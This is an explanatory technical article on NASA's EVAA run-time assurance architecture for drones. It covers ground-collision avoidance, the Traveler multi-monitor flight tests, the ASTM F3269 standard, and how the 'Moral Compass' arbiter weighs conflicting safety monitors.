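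Relying on the pilot gives up part of the advantage of automation, because the app must allow time for the pilot to respond and so must warn earlier than an automatic system would act. At 60 meters per second, the aircraft travels 120 meters if the pilot takes two seconds to respond. In the ridge example, that is about a third of the distance needed for the turn.

In July 2015, NASA took the app to AirVenture, a large gathering of private pilots in Wisconsin. General Aviation News (2015) reported that about 30 pilots would each fly up to 14 simulator scenarios, following the app's instructions to avoid the ground. NASA (2015) hoped the technology would soon reach phones or commercial cockpit displays.

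The team had by then begun to describe the system as having "variable autonomy". Skoog and James Less used the phrase in the title of a 2014 conference paper on the system's flight demonstration, and it remains part of EVAA's name. The phrase presumably means that the same software can either advise a pilot or fly the escape itself. NASA later planned to continue flight tests into 2020 with a Lancair, another light airplane, and to combine iGCAS with a system for avoiding other aircraft.

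## The first flights with several monitors, 2015 to 2017

Armstrong's next project, Traveler, put the ground-collision avoidance software for drones (iGCAS) on a small aircraft alongside monitors for other hazards, and used one switch to choose among them. It built on the 2011-2012 project, in which NASA flew a model quadcopter with trusted software that restricted the aircraft's decisions when it was about to hit the ground. About three years of internal funding followed. By January 2016, Skoog had partners at NASA's Langley Research Center, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the FAA.

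The project's name came with an ambitious scenario in which a drone responds to a call from someone hurt in the wilderness. The drone plans its own route, files a flight plan and takes off once somebody has loaded the medical supplies. It arranges to refuel on the way, lands near the victim and connects the victim to medical staff. In June 2016, Skoog planned two demonstrations as steps toward this. In early 2017, a drone would fly outside restricted airspace with a safety pilot watching. In early 2018, it would fly part of an emergency mission with no safety pilot and no radio link, using added sensors and protection against collisions with other aircraft.

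These dates were already later than those published three months earlier in Aviation Week's *NASA's Traveler To Demo 'Trustworthy' UAS Autonomy* (2016), which put the demonstrations in 2016 and 2017. Skoog's later briefings report the first phase of EVAA and the start of its flight tests, but they don't list either demonstration as an accomplishment.

### One mission function and three monitors

The mission function in Phase 1 was waypoint following, which steers the drone through a list of points on a map. EVAA treated it as untrusted, since a badly placed waypoint could lead the drone into a hillside. Three safety functions ran beside it:

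- **Ground-collision avoidance** compared the drone's escape paths with a stored terrain map and a database of obstacles.
- **The geofence** kept the drone inside approved airspace.
- **The forced-landing system** took over after a failure in flight. It was designed to use a map of risks on the ground to find the safest place to land or, if the drone could not reach one, the safest place to crash.

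Hook and Skoog associate the forced-landing system with "Sully", the airline pilot Chesley Sullenberger, who landed a jet without engine power on the Hudson River in 2009. The forced-landing system handles an emergency that the F-16 system does not cover.

All three functions relied on data loaded before the flight, so the monitors could not account for a crane put up after the team made its map. Sensors that detect obstacles in flight were part of the 2018 plan.

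*Trustworthy Autonomy Development and Flight Demonstration* (Skoog, 2017), an earlier version of the 2018 briefing, contains a diagram of the whole arrangement. Waypoint following and the monitors feed a "flight executive", which contains a health manager and the Moral Compass, here labeled "the Switch". A coupler connects the flight executive to the autopilot. Boxes for avoiding other aircraft and bad weather are marked for later phases.

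The team also wanted to use the safety functions before takeoff. Skoog told Aviation Week that the drone would get possible routes from Google Maps and run them through EVAA to see whether the risks were acceptable. It would then send a flight request to NASA's flight operations staff and text the team when it was time to carry the drone outside. If the weather changed during the flight, it could replan under the same limits.

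Because the planner and the monitors use the same logic, a route that passes the planner's check should rarely trigger a monitor later. However, one error can cause both to fail. If a tower is missing from the database, the planner will accept a route through it and the ground-collision monitor will not activate.

### How separate monitors affect each other

Skoog's stated objective for Phase 1 was to evaluate the "dynamic interaction" of several monitors with no integration between them, meaning that they would not exchange information or work out a joint maneuver. In the Phase 1 diagram, each monitor has its own recovery controller, and a component called the decider determines which controller the switch connects to the aircraft.

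This follows from the principle that each module handles one safety function, though the division was partly for convenience. Phase 1 treated hitting a tower and hitting a hill as the same hazard, while the later architecture lists obstacle avoidance separately.

Even if the monitors exchange no data, they still affect one another, because each can move the aircraft. Suppose a drone flying at 45 knots has to turn left to avoid a tower. At a 45-degree bank, its turn radius is about 55 meters, so a quarter turn takes it 55 meters to the left in under four seconds. If a no-fly zone begins 40 meters to the left, the geofence monitor will signal for control partway through the turn, even though the drone was in no danger of crossing the boundary when the turn began. A turn back to the right might then point the drone at the tower again.

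Latching each recovery until it is complete would stop control from switching back and forth between the two monitors. But the main reason for having an arbiter is to let the recovery from a more serious hazard interrupt the recovery from a less serious one, and a strict latch would prevent that.

Waiting for control has a cost too. Skoog and Hook (2019), in *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance for Small Aircraft Autopilots*, work through a simplified aircraft that must never bank more than 90 degrees. Its roll rate p changes according to

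dp/dt = u − 2p,

where u is the control input, which can be at most 90 degrees per second squared in either direction. The −2p term represents the air's resistance to rolling. Suppose the aircraft is rolling toward the limit at 60 degrees per second. Solving the equation gives the latest bank angle from which a recovery can still succeed:

| When full corrective control begins | Latest recoverable bank angle |
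|---|---|
| Immediately | 79 degrees |
| After half a second | 69 degrees |
| Never | 60 degrees |

Skoog and Hook included the half-second case to allow for a pilot's reaction time, but the same arithmetic applies to a monitor that has to wait while another one flies. If engineers set its boundary at 79 degrees, assuming it would get control at once, a half-second wait would let the aircraft roll to about 100 degrees. The actual roll could be greater, because the model assumes that nobody touches the controls during the delay, whereas the other monitor would be using them and might roll the aircraft further in the wrong direction.

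Telling each monitor about the others could prevent some of these conflicts, but it made sense to test the simpler, unintegrated version first.

### From requirements to flight in six months

Skoog's January 2016 briefing names two test aircraft, the QR4 and Elissa. According to Aviation Week, Elissa was a modified FireFLY6, a commercial flying-wing drone from BirdsEyeView Aerobotics that takes off and lands vertically. It had a wingspan of 60 inches, weighed up to 9 pounds and had three sets of pivoting rotors. The team did its early development on a smaller quadcopter, presumably the QR4.

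EVAA's logic ran on an Odroid-XU3, a small computer with a processor like the one in a Samsung smartphone. The computer was connected to the flight controls and held the ground-collision software, a route planner and the flight executive.

The 2017 briefing gives these dates:

| Date | What the team completed |
|---|---|
| November 2016 | Functional requirements |
| January 2017 | Installation of the research processor |
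| February 2017 | Software design |
| March 2017 | Coding, hardware-in-the-loop simulation and aircraft characterization tests |
| May 2017 | Sound and lighting installation, and integrated verification and validation |

EVAA's flight tests also began in May. Coding took about a month after the design was finished, perhaps because the team already had working ground-collision software.

In a hardware-in-the-loop simulation, the real flight computer controls a simulated aircraft. Engineers can crash the simulated aircraft repeatedly while they look for timing or connection problems that would not appear when running the code on a desktop computer. The characterization tests were flights to measure how the real drone responded, data the ground-collision monitor needed for its forecasts.

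The sound and lighting equipment was there to tell people what the drone was doing. Skoog's 2017 briefing lists "social interface functions" through which the autonomy expresses its intent, and a 2020 diagram by Hook and Skoog connects an "intent manager" to voice, sound and lights. Neither source describes the signals, so it is unclear what a bystander would have seen or heard when a monitor took control.

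Armstrong had reason to care about this because there had been confusion over who was flying in its single-monitor experiment. Skoog and Hook add that some F-16 test pilots made a similar mistake, thinking they had flown a recovery themselves until analysis after the flight showed that Auto GCAS had started it slightly earlier.

People could still intervene during the Traveler flights. The safety pilot had a separate radio link, and a commercial ground station had another for emergencies. The 2017 briefing marks these as test equipment, not part of the autonomous system.

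NASA set up three ranges for the work. The first, just north of Armstrong, had buildings, power lines, a tower and the old space shuttle hangar. "Nobody cares if we run into it," Skoog told Aviation Week of the hangar. The second, on Edwards Air Force Base, had gentle terrain, and the third, near Big Pine, California, had mountains and trees at high altitude. By June 2017 the team was using the Armstrong and Big Pine ranges.

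### A tower, a no-fly zone and three controllers

The only public evidence that EVAA resolved a conflict in flight during this phase is one slide in Skoog's 2018 briefing. The slide, headed "EVAA Command Delegation with Conflicting Multi-Monitor Resolution", appears among the flight test accomplishments. Two of its labels mark hazards, a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone, and three others read "Waypoint Following Control", "GeoFence Control" and "Ground Collision Avoidance Control".

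The three control labels most likely mark which function was flying the drone in each part of the flight. If so, waypoint following led the drone toward one of the hazards, one monitor took control, and then the other did. The geofence may have turned the drone away from the no-fly zone and toward the obstacle, or the ground-collision monitor may have turned it toward the no-fly zone. The labels do not show which monitor acted first. The heading suggests that both monitors signaled for control at once, but the labels would also fit a flight in which they acted one after the other.

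The labels also do not give a date, an aircraft or any distances. The June 2017 briefing has no such slide, so the flight probably took place after that briefing. The forced-landing system does not appear on the slide, and neither briefing reports a flight in which it took control.

The obstacle may not have been real, since the tower that Skoog described to Aviation Week was only 140 feet tall. The ground-collision monitor looks up obstacles in a database, so an imaginary 600-foot tower would trigger it as well as a real one, and the drone could not crash into it. This would be a reasonable way to test the switch, but it would not test whether the database was accurate.

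If the labels mean what they appear to, the flight showed that separately built monitors could take turns controlling a real drone without being integrated with each other. It is weaker evidence for the Moral Compass, because a switch with fixed priorities, such as ground first, geofence second and route last, could have produced the same three labels. To tell the two designs apart, the team would have to make the same monitors conflict in two situations with different harms at stake, and show that control went to the geofence in one and to the ground-collision monitor in the other.

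NASA's public briefings and project pages don't give the number of flights or conflicts, how often the switch changed controllers, or how closely the drone passed the hazards, or report whether anything failed. Hook and Skoog's 2020 talk describes the phase without giving results. NASA's *Autonomous Systems*, a later summary of research at Armstrong, covers EVAA only from 2019 onward. Hook, Skoog and colleagues produced an 11-page conference paper in March 2018, *Initial considerations of a multi-layered run time assurance approach to enable unpiloted aircraft*, but its title suggests that it covers design questions rather than flight statistics.

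The team probably recorded much of the missing information. Its ranges had a tracker weighing less than half a pound that NASA expected to locate the drone to within centimeters without relying on the drone's own navigation. Laser surveys mapped the obstacles, other instruments measured the wind, and the records shared a common clock. Together with a log from the switch, these records would show which monitors signaled for control, which one got it and how much room was left. Skoog and Hook had already learned from the single-monitor experiment that they needed thorough instrumentation to understand a monitor's behavior.

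Even a complete record of a few flights would be little evidence of the switch's reliability. To show with 95% confidence that the switch fails in fewer than one conflict in a hundred, the team would need about 300 independent conflicts without a failure. Flying 300 times at the same tower would not be enough, because the result would apply only to similar conflicts.

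## The full design and the industry standard, 2017 to 2020

While the Traveler team was starting to fly its monitors, a working group at ASTM International, which publishes voluntary technical standards, was writing one for run-time assurance that aircraft makers could cite to a regulator. ASTM approved the standard, F3269-17, on September 1, 2017. NASA drew on it for EVAA's second phase, a much larger design for the HQ-90, a drone that takes off on rotors and cruises on a wing. The Phase 2 design differs from the standard's published illustration in four places.

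### What the 2017 standard asked for

ASTM divided an aircraft's components into "pedigreed" ones, for which the manufacturer has evidence of acceptable risk, and "non-pedigreed" ones, for which it does not. The untrusted controller, which ASTM calls the complex function, can be non-pedigreed, but the components that guard against its failures must be pedigreed.

The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment and derives hard limits that the aircraft must never exceed. It then sets a soft limit inside each hard one, at which the switch acts. The gap between them has to cover the whole recovery time,

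T = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄,

where t₁ is the time needed to process the sensor data, t₂ the time the monitor and switch take to act, t₃ the time before the recovery function starts to maneuver the aircraft, and t₄ the time the aircraft then needs to get clear. If the first three add up to half a second, a drone at 45 knots covers about 12 meters before it even begins to turn.

A recovery can be temporary, after which the complex function regains control, or terminal, as with a forced landing. For aircraft with several recoveries, one of the standard's design tenets recommends ranking them by the state of the aircraft, their relative outcomes and the time each one needs, but leaves the ranking to the designer.

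Accounts differ on how much of this came from EVAA. Hook and Skoog write that an excited FAA told NASA it had "found the golden ring for certifying autonomy", and that ASTM then set up the working group to capture the EVAA concept. Skoog's 2018 briefing is more modest, tracing Armstrong's involvement to the center's work with the FAA on Auto GCAS and on checking data integrity.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the simplex architecture, proposed for control systems in 1998, and also credit research at the Air Force Research Laboratory. EVAA's flight tests began less than four months before ASTM approved the standard, so their results had little time to influence it. The published illustration also has only one monitor, so it leaves out the part of EVAA that was new.

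### What changed in 2021

In the second edition of its standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), ASTM dropped "flight" and "unmanned" from the title because the method may also suit piloted aircraft and ground systems. It also replaced the term "pedigreed" with "assured".

More importantly for EVAA, the new edition covers designs with several monitors. These designs must now have an arbitrator, which evaluates each monitor's recommendation and selects exactly one source of commands at a time. The system must also be able to switch from one recovery to another so that it can respond to a more serious hazard. ASTM suggests choosing the recovery with the lowest-risk outcome but does not prescribe a rule for the arbitrator.

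Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, credit papers by the EVAA team with influencing these requirements. Their account is better evidence of EVAA's influence than NASA's own slides, because they came from the FAA, Boeing, the German Aerospace Center and elsewhere. It isn't entirely independent, since they also thank Hook for his input. They end by asking researchers to study arbitration in more detail.

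In the revision, ASTM accepts several run-time assurance systems on one aircraft only if they do not compete to control the same output. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid arbitration by installing two complete safety systems that both command the autopilot.

The new edition also defines the conditions in which a system offers protection:

coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

Each R is the set of conditions in which the designer can show that one recovery works, and each M is the set in which one monitor can detect trouble. A condition is covered if it belongs to at least one R and at least one M, and the designer must not use the system in any other condition.

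Taken literally, the formula overstates coverage for an aircraft that faces several hazards. Suppose that in a canyon the traffic monitor works but the aircraft has no room for the escape turn, while the terrain monitor has no map but its climb would succeed. The formula counts the canyon as covered because one monitor and one recovery are available, but neither hazard has both a working monitor and a usable recovery. Nagarajan and colleagues state the condition more strictly, requiring a monitor that can trigger a suitable recovery. Designers of a system like EVAA would do better to calculate coverage separately for each hazard, and again for hazards that can occur together.

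The 2021 edition is still current in 2026. ASTM lists it as active and the 2017 edition as historical, and GlobalSpec's catalog shows no others. Shield AI is building its multi-monitor system to comply with that edition, according to Logan. Compliance does not certify an aircraft, so each manufacturer still has to satisfy its regulator. ASTM noted in the 2021 edition that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions.

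### Checking the data, the software and the aircraft

The public record of Phase 2 consists mainly of two diagrams, one in Skoog's 2018 briefing and one in Hook and Skoog's 2020 talk. The diagrams label the parts and the data that pass between them, but give little detail about how each part works.

On the HQ-90 drone, EVAA uses radar to detect airplanes ahead. It also receives data from satellite and inertial navigation, cameras, and ADS-B, the system through which aircraft broadcast their positions. The 2020 diagram adds microphones for detecting air traffic. It also marks the drone's data links to the ground as non-safety-critical, so losing one should not endanger the aircraft.

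The readings then go to the integrity manager, the first component on the signal's path that differs from the standard's illustration. The illustration has an input manager there instead, which in the 2017 edition combines sensor data and monitors the state of the sensors. EVAA's integrity manager also checks the software and the aircraft's behavior.

Its simplest tests are self-health checks, in which a component presumably reports whether it is working. Dynamic consistency checks compare separate measurements that should be related by a known physical law. In a steady, level turn, for example, an aircraft's heading changes at a rate of

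ω = g tan φ / V,

where φ is the bank angle and V is the speed. At 60 meters per second and a 45-degree bank, the heading should change by about 9 degrees per second. If it is changing by only 1 degree per second, at least one of the readings is wrong. NASA has not published the relationships that EVAA tests, so this one is only an illustration.

Such a check cannot identify which sensor has failed, and it works only if the measurements are independent. If the software estimates the bank angle from the rate of turn, as iGCAS can, the two will always agree, so comparing them would not reveal a fault. The same caution applies to any "derived data" that the integrity manager calculates from other readings.

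Hook and Skoog contrast integrity with redundancy. A large aircraft can carry three copies of a sensor and reject a reading that disagrees with the other two. A 115-pound drone has less room for spares, so comparing readings from the different sensors it already carries makes sense.

The outer-loop integrity verifier (OLIV) performs the third kind of check. An autopilot's outer loop steers toward a chosen heading or altitude, while its inner loop keeps the aircraft steady. Skoog and Hook first designed OLIV for light airplanes. It monitors the sensor data entering the autopilot and the control commands leaving it, and returns control to the pilot if the autopilot is approaching an unsafe condition.

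In EVAA, OLIV has three further tasks, which Skoog's diagram labels "boundary crosschecks", "monitor persistence checks" and "mission progress checks". The names suggest that OLIV tests whether the monitors' boundaries are consistent, whether a monitor's request for control has lasted too long, and whether the aircraft is making progress on its mission. A persistence check would be useful because a collision escape normally lasts seconds, so a monitor that has been flying the aircraft for five minutes is probably faulty.

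ASTM's 2021 edition brought the standard closer to EVAA's design. The input manager must now check all data for dynamic consistency and report qualities such as accuracy and delay. EVAA similarly sends each monitor "input data & associated uncertainty". The terrain monitor can use the uncertainty directly, since its search circles grow with the possible error in the aircraft's position.

### Which monitors NASA planned and which it built

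The design differs from the standard's illustration in using several monitors. In the example, the checked radar data would reach two traffic monitors, one that keeps the drone "well clear" of other aircraft (far enough away that no emergency develops) and another that acts when a collision is imminent.

NASA divided the software into four builds. The first only read the sensors, and the second let EVAA fly escape maneuvers when a person triggered them. The third added automatic protection against terrain and traffic collisions, and the fourth was to add most of the other monitors. The table combines this plan with NASA's later account of simulator tests and with what Skoog told Aviation Week in May 2021.

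| Hazard | Monitor | Status by 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | iGCAS | Built and run in simulators |
| Imminent collision with another aircraft | iACAS | Built and run in simulators |
| Other aircraft coming too close | Well clear, earlier called separation assurance | Planned for the fourth build |
| Towers and other obstacles | Obstacle avoidance | Running by spring 2021 |
| Forbidden airspace | Geofence | In the Traveler drone; running in the new software by spring 2021 |
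| Bad weather | Weather avoidance | Planned but not included |
| People on the ground | Person avoidance; privacy and personal space | Planned in 2018; absent from the 2020 diagram |

In the 2020 diagram, the terrain and air-collision monitors appear to send a type of maneuver and its consequence, while the geofence, well-clear and obstacle-spacing monitors appear to report boundary violations, probably to a route planner. This division would make sense, because a drone may have time to plan a new route when it is approaching a no-fly zone but not when it is about to hit a hillside.

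### From a request to a maneuver

If the airplane in the example keeps coming, the air-collision monitor requests an escape maneuver. The Moral Compass compares the monitor's consequence with those of the other parties and gives control to the party with the highest consequence. Skoog's diagram shows three possible results: a maneuver, a new route, or "Nothing", which presumably leaves the mission function in charge.

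One label in the 2018 diagram, "Non-Viable Maneuvers by Consequence", suggests that monitors could also rule out one another's escape maneuvers. In the iGCAS patent, only the terrain monitor could do this. Maneuver selection might then replace a ruled-out left turn with a climb. The 2020 diagram omits the label, so it is unclear whether NASA kept the idea.

EVAA also departs from the standard by splitting up the recovery function. In the standard's illustration, a recovery function is a trusted controller with its own output to the switch. In EVAA, the monitor only requests a maneuver, such as a climbing left turn, and the coupler translates the request for the existing autopilot, as in iGCAS.

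The split makes EVAA easier to move between aircraft. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity*, NASA's 2021 project summary, describes the coupler as the layer that hides each aircraft's hardware from the rest of the software. Skoog's 2018 diagram lists couplers for the Elissa drone, the HQ series, a light airplane called the Cozy and a towed glider.

Engineers also have to fit the monitors' forecasts to each new aircraft. Chief engineer Nelson Brown said the team would use tests of the second build to predict how much space each escape maneuver needs.

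Unlike the autopilot in the 2016 proposal for light airplanes, the HQ-90's autopilot has to be trustworthy, because it also flies the aircraft during a rescue. ASTM's 2017 edition puts certified autopilots in the "vehicle management system", downstream of the switch, and relies on other standards for their requirements.

### What happens when the aircraft itself fails

Adding an engine monitor to the collision monitors would not be enough to handle an engine failure. Collision monitors are designed for a working aircraft that can resume its mission after a short escape. Without an engine, the mission is over, and the collision monitors' forecasts may be wrong because the aircraft can no longer hold a climb. A drone that glides ten meters forward for every meter of height it loses cannot climb over a ridge ahead, even if it could have done so a minute earlier.

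EVAA therefore handles the aircraft's health mainly through the integrity manager and contingency functions. These include the forced-landing system, "Where-to-Land", "RTB" (presumably return to base), and geo-recovery, which brings the aircraft back to its permitted area. Skoog's 2018 diagram places protection against loss of control in the flight control system instead.

A second switch brings these functions into use. According to Hook and Skoog, it is meant to address what should happen when integrity degrades and to let the safety monitors keep working in an emergency. Their diagram most likely means that the second switch replaces the mission's guidance with that of a contingency function, while the first can still give control to a collision monitor. In the diagram, the forced-landing system and geo-recovery supply "Mission Guidance and Consequence", much as an ordinary mission function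 would.

If that is right, the forced-landing system can steer the powerless drone toward a field, and the terrain monitor can still turn it away from a hill on the way. This arrangement can also meet the 2021 requirement for exactly one source of commands if the two switches work in series.

Hook and Skoog also mention "certitude differences with emergency systems" but don't explain the phrase. It probably refers to the level of certainty required before a system acts. The F-16's ground-collision system does nothing when its data seem unreliable, which is reasonable when a pilot is flying. Doing nothing may be the worst choice for a pilotless drone that has lost its engine or its position, so an emergency function may have to act on evidence too uncertain to trigger a normal monitor.

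The forced-landing system creates another difficulty because it deliberately brings the aircraft to the ground, which the terrain monitor is designed to prevent. The monitor must at some point allow the landing, but NASA's slides do not explain how. Engineers could disable the monitor near the chosen site, but this would remove protection when an error in the map or the drone's estimated position could be most dangerous.

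NASA reports that it evaluated the forced-landing system in several ways, including field inspections, and that in rural and wilderness areas the results matched or exceeded what a human pilot could achieve by line of sight. This is encouraging for the wilderness flights EVAA's designers had in mind, but NASA gives no success rate. Its claim also does not cover cities, where a drone has fewer open places to land and more people to avoid.

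### One program for several hazards

The monitors have separate jobs, but by spring 2021 they shared much of their code. Skoog told Aviation Week that the latest version used "the very same code" to avoid aircraft, terrain, obstacles and restricted airspace. They could share it because the prediction loop inherited from the F-16 works for any hazard whose position the software can forecast.

Sharing the code leaves engineers with less to verify, makes the system easier to extend, and means that a correction made for one monitor applies to the others. Skoog said that some new capabilities had needed only a few lines of code, and estimated that the team could get weather avoidance running in a simulator in less than four weeks. Verifying the addition could take much longer, because adding a sixth monitor, for example, would create five new pairs of hazards to check.

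Sharing collision code means that one mistake can affect several monitors. If the code underestimates how much room a turn needs, every monitor that relies on it may act too late. The monitors also share a map manager and a trajectory manager, which Hook and Skoog call helper functions, and their diagram of the HQ-90 shows a single EVAA processor. So giving each monitor its own collision code would remove only some of the common points of failure.

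Shared faults do the most damage where one monitor is supposed to back up another. Suppose, using invented rates, that the well-clear and air-collision monitors each fail in one out of 1,000 dangerous encounters. If the failures are independent, both monitors will fail together in one encounter out of a million. But if one in 20 of each monitor's failures comes from a fault they share, both will fail in about one encounter out of 20,000, which is 50 times as often.

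Terrain and traffic monitors do not back each other up in this way, because a working traffic monitor cannot keep a drone from flying into a hill. A shared fault could still remove both protections at once. OLIV's boundary checks might miss that fault if they only compare monitors, since monitors with the same mistake could produce matching outputs.

The alternative is to build monitors that use different methods and inputs, which ASTM's 2021 edition allows but does not require. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration at Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, that followed the 2017 standard and used diverse monitors to guard a learned component. Different methods are less likely to share a mistake, but engineers have to verify each one separately.

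EVAA's shared code is compatible with Skoog's argument that separate monitors are easier to verify, but it does not support the stronger claim that the monitors will fail independently. To make that claim, a manufacturer would have to identify everything the monitors share, including their sensors, maps, forecasts, code and processor, and calculate how a failure in each would affect all the monitors.

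## How EVAA chooses between conflicting monitors

EVAA settles a conflict between monitors by choosing one to control the aircraft. On Aviation Week's podcast, Skoog compared this to an airplane with two sets of controls, where the crew must always know which pilot is flying. EVAA chooses by comparing each monitor's consequence, a number that rates the harm that will follow if that monitor does not get control.

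### The rule

A monitor that requests control predicts the harm that will follow if it is denied. It then uses the rules of behavior, a replaceable set of weightings, to convert that harm into a consequence. The Moral Compass, EVAA's arbiter, receives the consequences and, as Skoog told Aviation Week, "purely selects what is the highest consequence". The party with the highest consequence then flies the aircraft.

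The mission apparently competes too, since Hook and Skoog's 2020 diagram shows it with a consequence of its own. If A is the set of monitors requesting control, and cᵢ is the consequence of party i, control goes to

winner = argmax cᵢ, for i in A ∪ {mission}.

"Argmax" means the party with the largest value. NASA has not published EVAA's code, but the rule amounts to this:

```
repeat:
    candidates = [mission]
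    for each monitor:
        if the aircraft is about to cross the monitor's boundary:
            add the monitor to candidates
    for each candidate:
        harm = what will happen if the candidate does not get control
        consequence = harm, weighted by the rules of behavior
    winner = the candidate with the highest consequence
    give control to the winner
```

When no monitor requests control, the mission is the only candidate, so it continues. When a monitor does request control, it usually takes priority over the mission, but not necessarily. Skoog told NASA that the rules of behavior "dictate when safety should outweigh the mission", which implies that some missions outweigh some minor hazards. For example, a drone carrying a defibrillator might reasonably fly over a street it would otherwise avoid because of noise.

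The Moral Compass gives control to the monitor with the highest consequence, meaning what happens if that monitor is overruled. Skoog told Aviation Week that a driver should choose the option with the least consequence. In his example, a cat jumps out in front of a car and the only way around it is off a cliff, so the driver should hit the cat. The Moral Compass would make the same choice. Overruling the cliff monitor would send the car off the cliff, so that monitor has the higher consequence and gets control. With only two options, the two rules always lead to the same choice if the ratings are right, but with more options they can lead to different choices.

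A fixed order of priority could not account for who is in danger, although it would be simpler. It would rank a collision with another aircraft above a collision with the ground whether the other aircraft carried 200 people or none. In one case in NASA's record of the 2011-2012 project, a fixed order would not be enough, because after losing a motor the aircraft was to use maps of buildings and population density to choose where to land or crash.

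### Who sets the weightings

A regulator, or whoever has authority over the place where the aircraft flies, would set the weightings. Warwick described to Aviation Week's listeners a drone crossing open country in Oklahoma and then entering the airspace over Tulsa, where it loads the local authority's rules on privacy and noise. He also recalled that some people had worried about NASA's test flights disturbing wild animals, and that Skoog took the concern seriously and built it into the rules.

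The choice remains deterministic even though the rules change. Suppose a mission has a consequence of 1, and a noise monitor has a consequence of 0 over open country and 3 over Tulsa. The mission always wins over open country and always loses to the noise monitor over Tulsa. Because the arbiter does not learn from experience or choose at random, anyone who knows the aircraft's data, its location and the rules in force can calculate the winner beforehand.

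Engineers can replace the rules without rewriting the arbiter, but doing so still creates work. The five monitors and the mission form 15 pairs that could compete for control, and a new weighting might reverse the result in any of them. Skoog planned to put the aircraft through many hazardous situations in flight and simulation until the data showed that it could be trusted to follow the rules as well as a person. These tests can show that an aircraft follows its rules, but someone still has to judge whether the rules are good.

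A reader who commented on the podcast's transcript objected that moral compasses differ from place to place, and asked about one defined by Nazis or al-Qaeda. Skoog had partly addressed this objection in the podcast, where he said that people may not all share the same morals and that the architecture "does not dictate what that weighting should be".

His remark is a good answer to anyone who fears that NASA would impose one set of values on every country. But the Moral Compass would apply cruel rules as reliably as humane ones, so protection against bad values has to come from the authority that approves the rules. NASA also has not published guidance on whose rules apply to a drone collision that begins on one side of a border and would end on the other.

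The framework is also less neutral than Skoog's remark suggests. To compare two harms, it must put them on one scale, which is awkward for a society that believes some harms should never be traded off against others. A harm can also influence the choice only if a monitor or the mission reports it. The 2020 diagram has no monitor for people on the ground, so unless another part of the system accounts for them, no weighting in the rules can protect them from an escape maneuver.

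### A drone between a ridge and an airplane

NASA published an order of priorities for its own aircraft. Skoog's 2018 briefing labels air-collision avoidance "Loss of life", ground-collision avoidance "Loss of property", and keeping a normal distance from other aircraft "Behavioral". This order makes sense for a drone with nobody aboard, because hitting a crewed airplane could kill people, while hitting a hillside would destroy only the drone.

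Suppose such a drone has a ridge on its left and an airplane with two people aboard on its right. The air-collision monitor requests a left turn, and the terrain monitor requests a right turn. The rules of behavior assign 100 points to each person killed and 5 to each aircraft destroyed. The numbers in this example are invented. For now, assume both collisions are certain and fatal unless the drone avoids them.

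| Party | Harm if it does not get control | Consequence with nobody aboard the drone | Consequence with three people aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-collision monitor | The drone hits the airplane | 210 | 510 |
| Terrain monitor | The drone hits the ridge | 5 | 305 |
| Well-clear monitor | The drone flies too close to the airplane | 2 | 2 |
| Mission | The drone arrives late | 1 | 1 |

With nobody aboard, the air-collision monitor wins by 210 to 5. The drone turns left and probably hits the ridge. This result is intended, since NASA writes that EVAA may in some circumstances allow the destruction of the drone to avoid a piloted aircraft. If there is still room once the airplane has passed, the terrain monitor gets control. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a pilot who deals with the most critical problem first and then the next.

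When the drone carries people, the published order is not enough to choose between the monitors, because both collisions are then labeled as loss of life. Counting the people at risk still gives the air-collision monitor priority. A collision in the air would kill the three people on the drone and the two in the airplane, while hitting the ridge would kill only the three on the drone.

That result assumes that both collisions are certain. The ridge will not move, but the airplane's pilot might turn away, or the two aircraft might miss each other. Suppose the chance of a collision in the air is 30% if the drone turns right. Multiplying the harm by this chance reduces the air-collision monitor's consequence from 510 to 153, below the terrain monitor's 305, so the drone now turns right, away from the ridge. With nobody aboard the drone, the same calculation gives 63 for the air-collision monitor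 and 5 for the terrain monitor, so the drone still turns toward the ridge.

### Whether the rating includes probability

NASA's descriptions leave it unclear whether EVAA multiplies severity by probability. Skoog told Aviation Week that each monitor assesses "what the consequences will be" if it does not get control, which could refer to severity alone. His 2018 briefing uses the phrase "risk-based decision making", and risk usually combines severity with probability. A later NASA article says the Moral Compass switches control by "weighing the odds of safety". The last two descriptions suggest that the rating includes probability, but no published formula confirms this.

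The difference matters most when a severe harm is unlikely. With a rating based on severity alone, EVAA would fly the three people into the ridge to avoid a 5% chance of hitting the airplane. Including probability in the rating would prevent this, but the rating would then depend on how well the monitor can estimate the chance of a collision.

In the example, the air-collision monitor should take priority if the chance of an air collision is above 305/510, or about 60%. If the monitor can only estimate that chance as between 50% and 70%, the rule can't determine which monitor to choose. With nobody aboard, the threshold is 5/210, or about 2.4%, so the air-collision monitor should take priority anywhere in that range. The rule is therefore easier to apply to drones without people aboard, the aircraft NASA primarily intended EVAA for.

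NASA writes that EVAA puts human safety above property, and property above the mission, but this ranking could be strict or weighted. Under a strict ranking, the drone would accept certain destruction to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming somebody. With the invented weightings, it would accept destruction only if the chance of a collision were above 2.4%. Civil aviation does not normally try to eliminate every remote risk whatever the sacrifice, but NASA has not said which kind of ranking it programmed.

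EVAA sends an uncertainty with each input, which would help a monitor estimate probabilities, but NASA has not published how a monitor turns that uncertainty into a consequence.

### When the highest consequence is the right choice

The Moral Compass gives control to the party whose hazard has the highest consequence. This keeps the worst remaining hazard as small as possible if each party's maneuver removes its own hazard and has no other effect. If c₁ is the highest consequence and c₂ the next highest, giving control to the party with hazard c₁ leaves c₂ as the worst remaining hazard, while giving it to any other party leaves c₁, which is at least as large.

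The argument fails if the winning maneuver doesn't work. Suppose a drone will drift into a no-fly zone whatever it does, and the geofence monitor's consequence is 50. The drone could still avoid a tower, for which the terrain monitor's consequence is 5. If the geofence monitor gets control, the drone will still enter the zone, and it will also hit the tower. It would be better to rate each monitor by the harm it can prevent, which is the harm without its maneuver minus the harm with it. The geofence monitor's rating would then be 50 − 50 = 0. Perhaps EVAA's monitors lower their ratings when their maneuvers can no longer succeed, but NASA's public descriptions include only the harm of not getting control.

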